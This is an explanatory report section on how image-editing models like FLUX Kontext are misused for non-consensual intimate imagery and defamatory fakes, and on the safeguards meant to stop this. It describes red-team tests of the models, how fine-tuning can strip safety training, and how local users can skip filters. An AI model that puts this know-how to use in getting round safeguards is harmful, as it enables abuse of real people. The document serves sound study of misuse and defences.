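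Masks and boxes protect only the parts of a photo outside them. To make the woman in the red coat smile, the model still has to regenerate at least part of her face, and covering the street in snow changes almost the whole photo.

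## Editing photos of real people: misuse and safeguards

Before models like Kontext, a user who wanted new pictures of a particular person usually trained a LoRA on that person's face. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that this took at least about 20 clear photos, which made celebrities the easiest targets for abuse. An editing model needs only one photo, and most people have at least one that someone else could copy.

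The qualities that make Kontext a good editor also make its misuse more harmful. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that abusers want in a sexual fake: a realistic look, nudity or sexual content, and a recognizable person. A good editing model produces realistic pictures with recognizable faces whatever the user's purpose. Developers can't remove either quality without ruining the product, so their safeguards have to block the sexual content.

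Independent measurements confirm that Kontext keeps faces recognizable. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) gave Kontext [dev] portraits of well-known people and compared the faces before and after editing. Similarity scores averaged about 0.78 for a plain new photo of the person and between 0.60 and 0.75 for edits such as adding glasses or make-up.

A fake doesn't have to be sexual to cause harm. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, list fraud, defamation and political disinformation among the uses of edited photos. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, built 300 test cases around synthetic people, divided equally between ordinary edits, defamation and graphic violence. Half the edits changed the existing scene and half moved the person into a new one. Human raters judged that FLUX.2, Kontext's successor, succeeded in about 89% of cases in each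 half. (Both halves include harmless edits, so this is not a success rate for harmful ones.)

Deceptive edits are also harder to block automatically. Software can check a picture for nudity, but it can't determine from a picture of a man leaving a police station whether he was ever there. The same picture might have been made for a crime drama or to ruin someone's reputation.

### The 4chan study

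The best evidence on how people use image models for sexual abuse comes from Cui and colleagues. They studied a section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. Over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items:

| Type | Items |
|---|---|
| Fully generated images | 13,539 |
| Videos | 8,203 |
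| Real photos in which AI had removed clothing | 2,363 |

These are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. The researchers found that more than 98% of a sample of 200 videos were AI-generated sexual content, and then counted every video they could process.

Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research, but part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because one of the main sites in that research allowed only celebrity targets. The software that separated celebrities from other people was only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. If all its errors counted celebrities as non-celebrities, the true share could be as low as 44%.

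The requests are stronger evidence that ordinary people are now common targets. Of 16,876 requests, 74.8% concerned non-celebrities, which would still be a majority after allowing for the same error rate. The researchers also defined celebrity broadly, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform.

Cui and colleagues used Hive's detection software to identify the most likely source of each image. The software attributed 15.3% of the fully generated images, or about 2,070, to Flux models and 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family. Flux was also the base of 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that users shared on the forum. That percentage covers all the shared models, not just the 1,451 that their publishers described as sexual.

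None of these figures shows how often people used Kontext or Fill. The label "Flux" doesn't distinguish them from the original text-to-image model, which can depict a particular person with a LoRA. The study also left the 2,363 undressing edits out of this analysis, because detectors often mistake a partly edited photo for a real one. Those edits most closely match what Fill and Kontext do, so the two tools' share of the abuse could be higher or lower than the Flux figures suggest.

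In a paper on protecting photos, Shen and colleagues include violent, sexual and misleading edits that they made with Kontext, so the downloadable model can produce such pictures, at least in a laboratory. Neither their paper nor the 4chan study links Kontext or Fill to a particular real-world case.

### How Black Forest Labs tried to prevent abuse

NVIDIA, which also offers Kontext [dev], reproduces Black Forest Labs' account of its safeguards, which begin with the training data. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual and other unsuitable content from the first-stage training data. For the later stage, it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This last step can find only images that someone has already identified.

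A model can combine things it learned separately, so removing only illegal images is not enough. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a later post about FLUX.2, gives this as a reason for also filtering out legal nudity and pornography.

The company then fine-tuned Kontext in several rounds to suppress certain concepts and behaviors, to try to prevent it from producing NCII or CSAM from text alone or from text and an uploaded photo. In this account, the company doesn't explain what examples it used or how it kept this training from weakening ordinary edits of people.

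Outside testers tried to make 21 checkpoints of Kontext [pro] and [dev] produce nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, then tested the proposed release versions again. According to Black Forest Labs, the final models showed "very high resilience", and [dev] resisted better than similar open-weight models. The company doesn't give failure rates or the number of attempts, and it doesn't name the testers or the models it used for comparison.

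Black Forest Labs' own hosted service adds filters for prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images. Hive, whose detector Cui and colleagues used, supplies the filters for NCII and CSAM. Customers can't adjust or remove these, but they can adjust the filters for other content, such as gore. Black Forest Labs also watches for patterns of abuse and may ban repeat offenders. Its description of these safeguards covers only its own service, although partner companies also host Kontext.

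The service also attaches signed metadata that follows C2PA, a standard for recording how an image was made. Other software can use the cryptographic signature to check that the record is genuine. This is the safeguard most relevant to deceptive edits, since a false picture may contain nothing that a filter would block. It helps only while the record stays attached to the file, and a picture without one could be a real photo or a fake from another source.

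When Black Forest Labs released Kontext [dev] in June 2025, it updated the non-commercial licence for its FLUX.1 [dev] models to require users to run content filters or review images manually, and to follow any laws on marking AI-generated content. The code for Kontext [dev] includes filters, and the company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review.

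### What remains on a private computer

Most of these safeguards depend on someone other than the person making the picture. On a private computer, that person controls everything except what the company built into the weights:

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data and safety fine-tuning | Built into the model | Built in, but further training may weaken them |
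| Filters for NCII and CSAM | Compulsory | Supplied, but the user decides whether to run them |
| C2PA metadata | Added automatically | Only if the user adds it |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | The company sees no prompts or pictures |
| Usage rules | The company can close an account | The licence applies, but is hard to enforce |

The licence still has some value against businesses and public websites, which Black Forest Labs can identify. The company reports that it sends takedown requests to those that misuse its models. Random checks of known deployers won't find an individual who edits a classmate's photo at home.

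Protection against misuse on a private computer therefore depends mainly on data filtering and safety fine-tuning, and Black Forest Labs has published no figures on how well either works in Kontext.

### Later tests of FLUX.2

In February 2026, Black Forest Labs did publish figures for FLUX.2, which give some idea of what the company's approach can achieve, though they don't cover Kontext. It hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, to evaluate five downloadable FLUX.2 models and leading open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded images. Human reviewers classified the results by criteria such as whether a picture showed a person undressed and still identifiable.

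The FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as the rival models. Safety training had reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The small [klein] models, which the company expected people to run locally most often, produced the fewest violations. The company deserves credit for having outsiders test uploaded photos as well as text.

The published results, though, show each model's violation rate only as a fraction of the rate for the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If an early checkpoint had failed on half the prompts, a 98% reduction would leave failures on 1% of them, and a 77% reduction would leave 11.5%. The comparison is also uneven, because Cinder used just one type of attack on models that accept only text or only image inputs.

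A low success rate may not stop someone who can try as often as they like. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has lost a concept will probably keep failing to produce it. Still, the reductions probably do more against casual misuse than against a persistent user. Black Forest Labs reports that standard moderation would remove nearly all the remaining safeguard failures, but someone running the model privately can leave it out.

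The tests did not measure how well the safeguards survive further training, including with LoRAs. The company acknowledges this but says its embedded safeguards "should raise the expertise, data, and compute barrier" to abuse. It also expects websites that host models to keep getting better at removing abusive ones.

The 4chan study offers some support for this argument. Most people who requested images there lacked the skill to make them, and the researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to a response. The true rate is probably higher, because their face-matching software missed some responses. About a fifth of all items came from 61 users, identifiable by their usernames. Making abuse harder for such a small group could reduce the total.

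But one skilled person can modify a model once and share it with many unskilled users. Wan, an open video model, is also a discouraging example. Its developers reported filtering inappropriate content from its training data, but users can restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos in the study to Wan. FLUX.2 has additional safety training, so its safeguards may be harder to remove, but only a fine-tuning test would show how much harder.

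Removing abusive models after release has also had limited success. Cui and colleagues found that the original hosts had deleted most of the sexual models in their sample at least once, but copies were still available.

### Protecting photos and removing fakes

Some researchers protect photos before they are posted by adding faint noise meant to make editing models fail. Qiwei and colleagues tested four such methods on pictures of 648 synthetic people, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. Only AdvPaint worked well, scoring 0.95 out of 1 for preventing nudity, and only when the region it assumed an attacker would edit exactly matched the real one. A small mismatch lowered the score to 0.74 and a larger one to 0.28. The researchers expect these methods to work even less well on editors based on FLUX. Two newer methods target Kontext [dev]. Shen and colleagues' DeContext reduces the model's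 attention to the photo as it generates the new image, so that the result shows a different person. In one set of portraits, it cut face similarity from 0.79 to 0.12. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) instead increases that attention until Kontext copies the photo rather than editing it. In tests on 30 full-body pictures, with an AI model judging changes of clothing and scene, this reduced successful edits from 81.6% to 5.1%, compared with 24.9% for DeContext. The method needs access to the editor's weights and about 11 minutes of computing per photo, and the researchers did not test whether image compression or deliberate noise removal would defeat it. Nasery and colleagues use noise to trigger the safety filters of hosted editors, which can't help against someone who runs a model without filters. None of these methods can protect copies of a photo that are already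 in circulation.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, deals with images after someone has published them. It makes knowingly publishing NCII, including AI-generated images, a crime. It also requires online platforms to give people a way to report such images and to remove them, along with any copies, within 48 hours, according to government advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. Victims can now report a platform that misses the deadline through a government website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Federal authorities have also seized websites that published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous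 women* (2026). The Act doesn't cover a defamatory picture of someone fully clothed in an innocent pose. Its 48-hour deadline also starts only when someone asks for an image to be removed, and many victims may not know there is anything to report. On 4chan, for example, sexual images of non-celebrities rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared.
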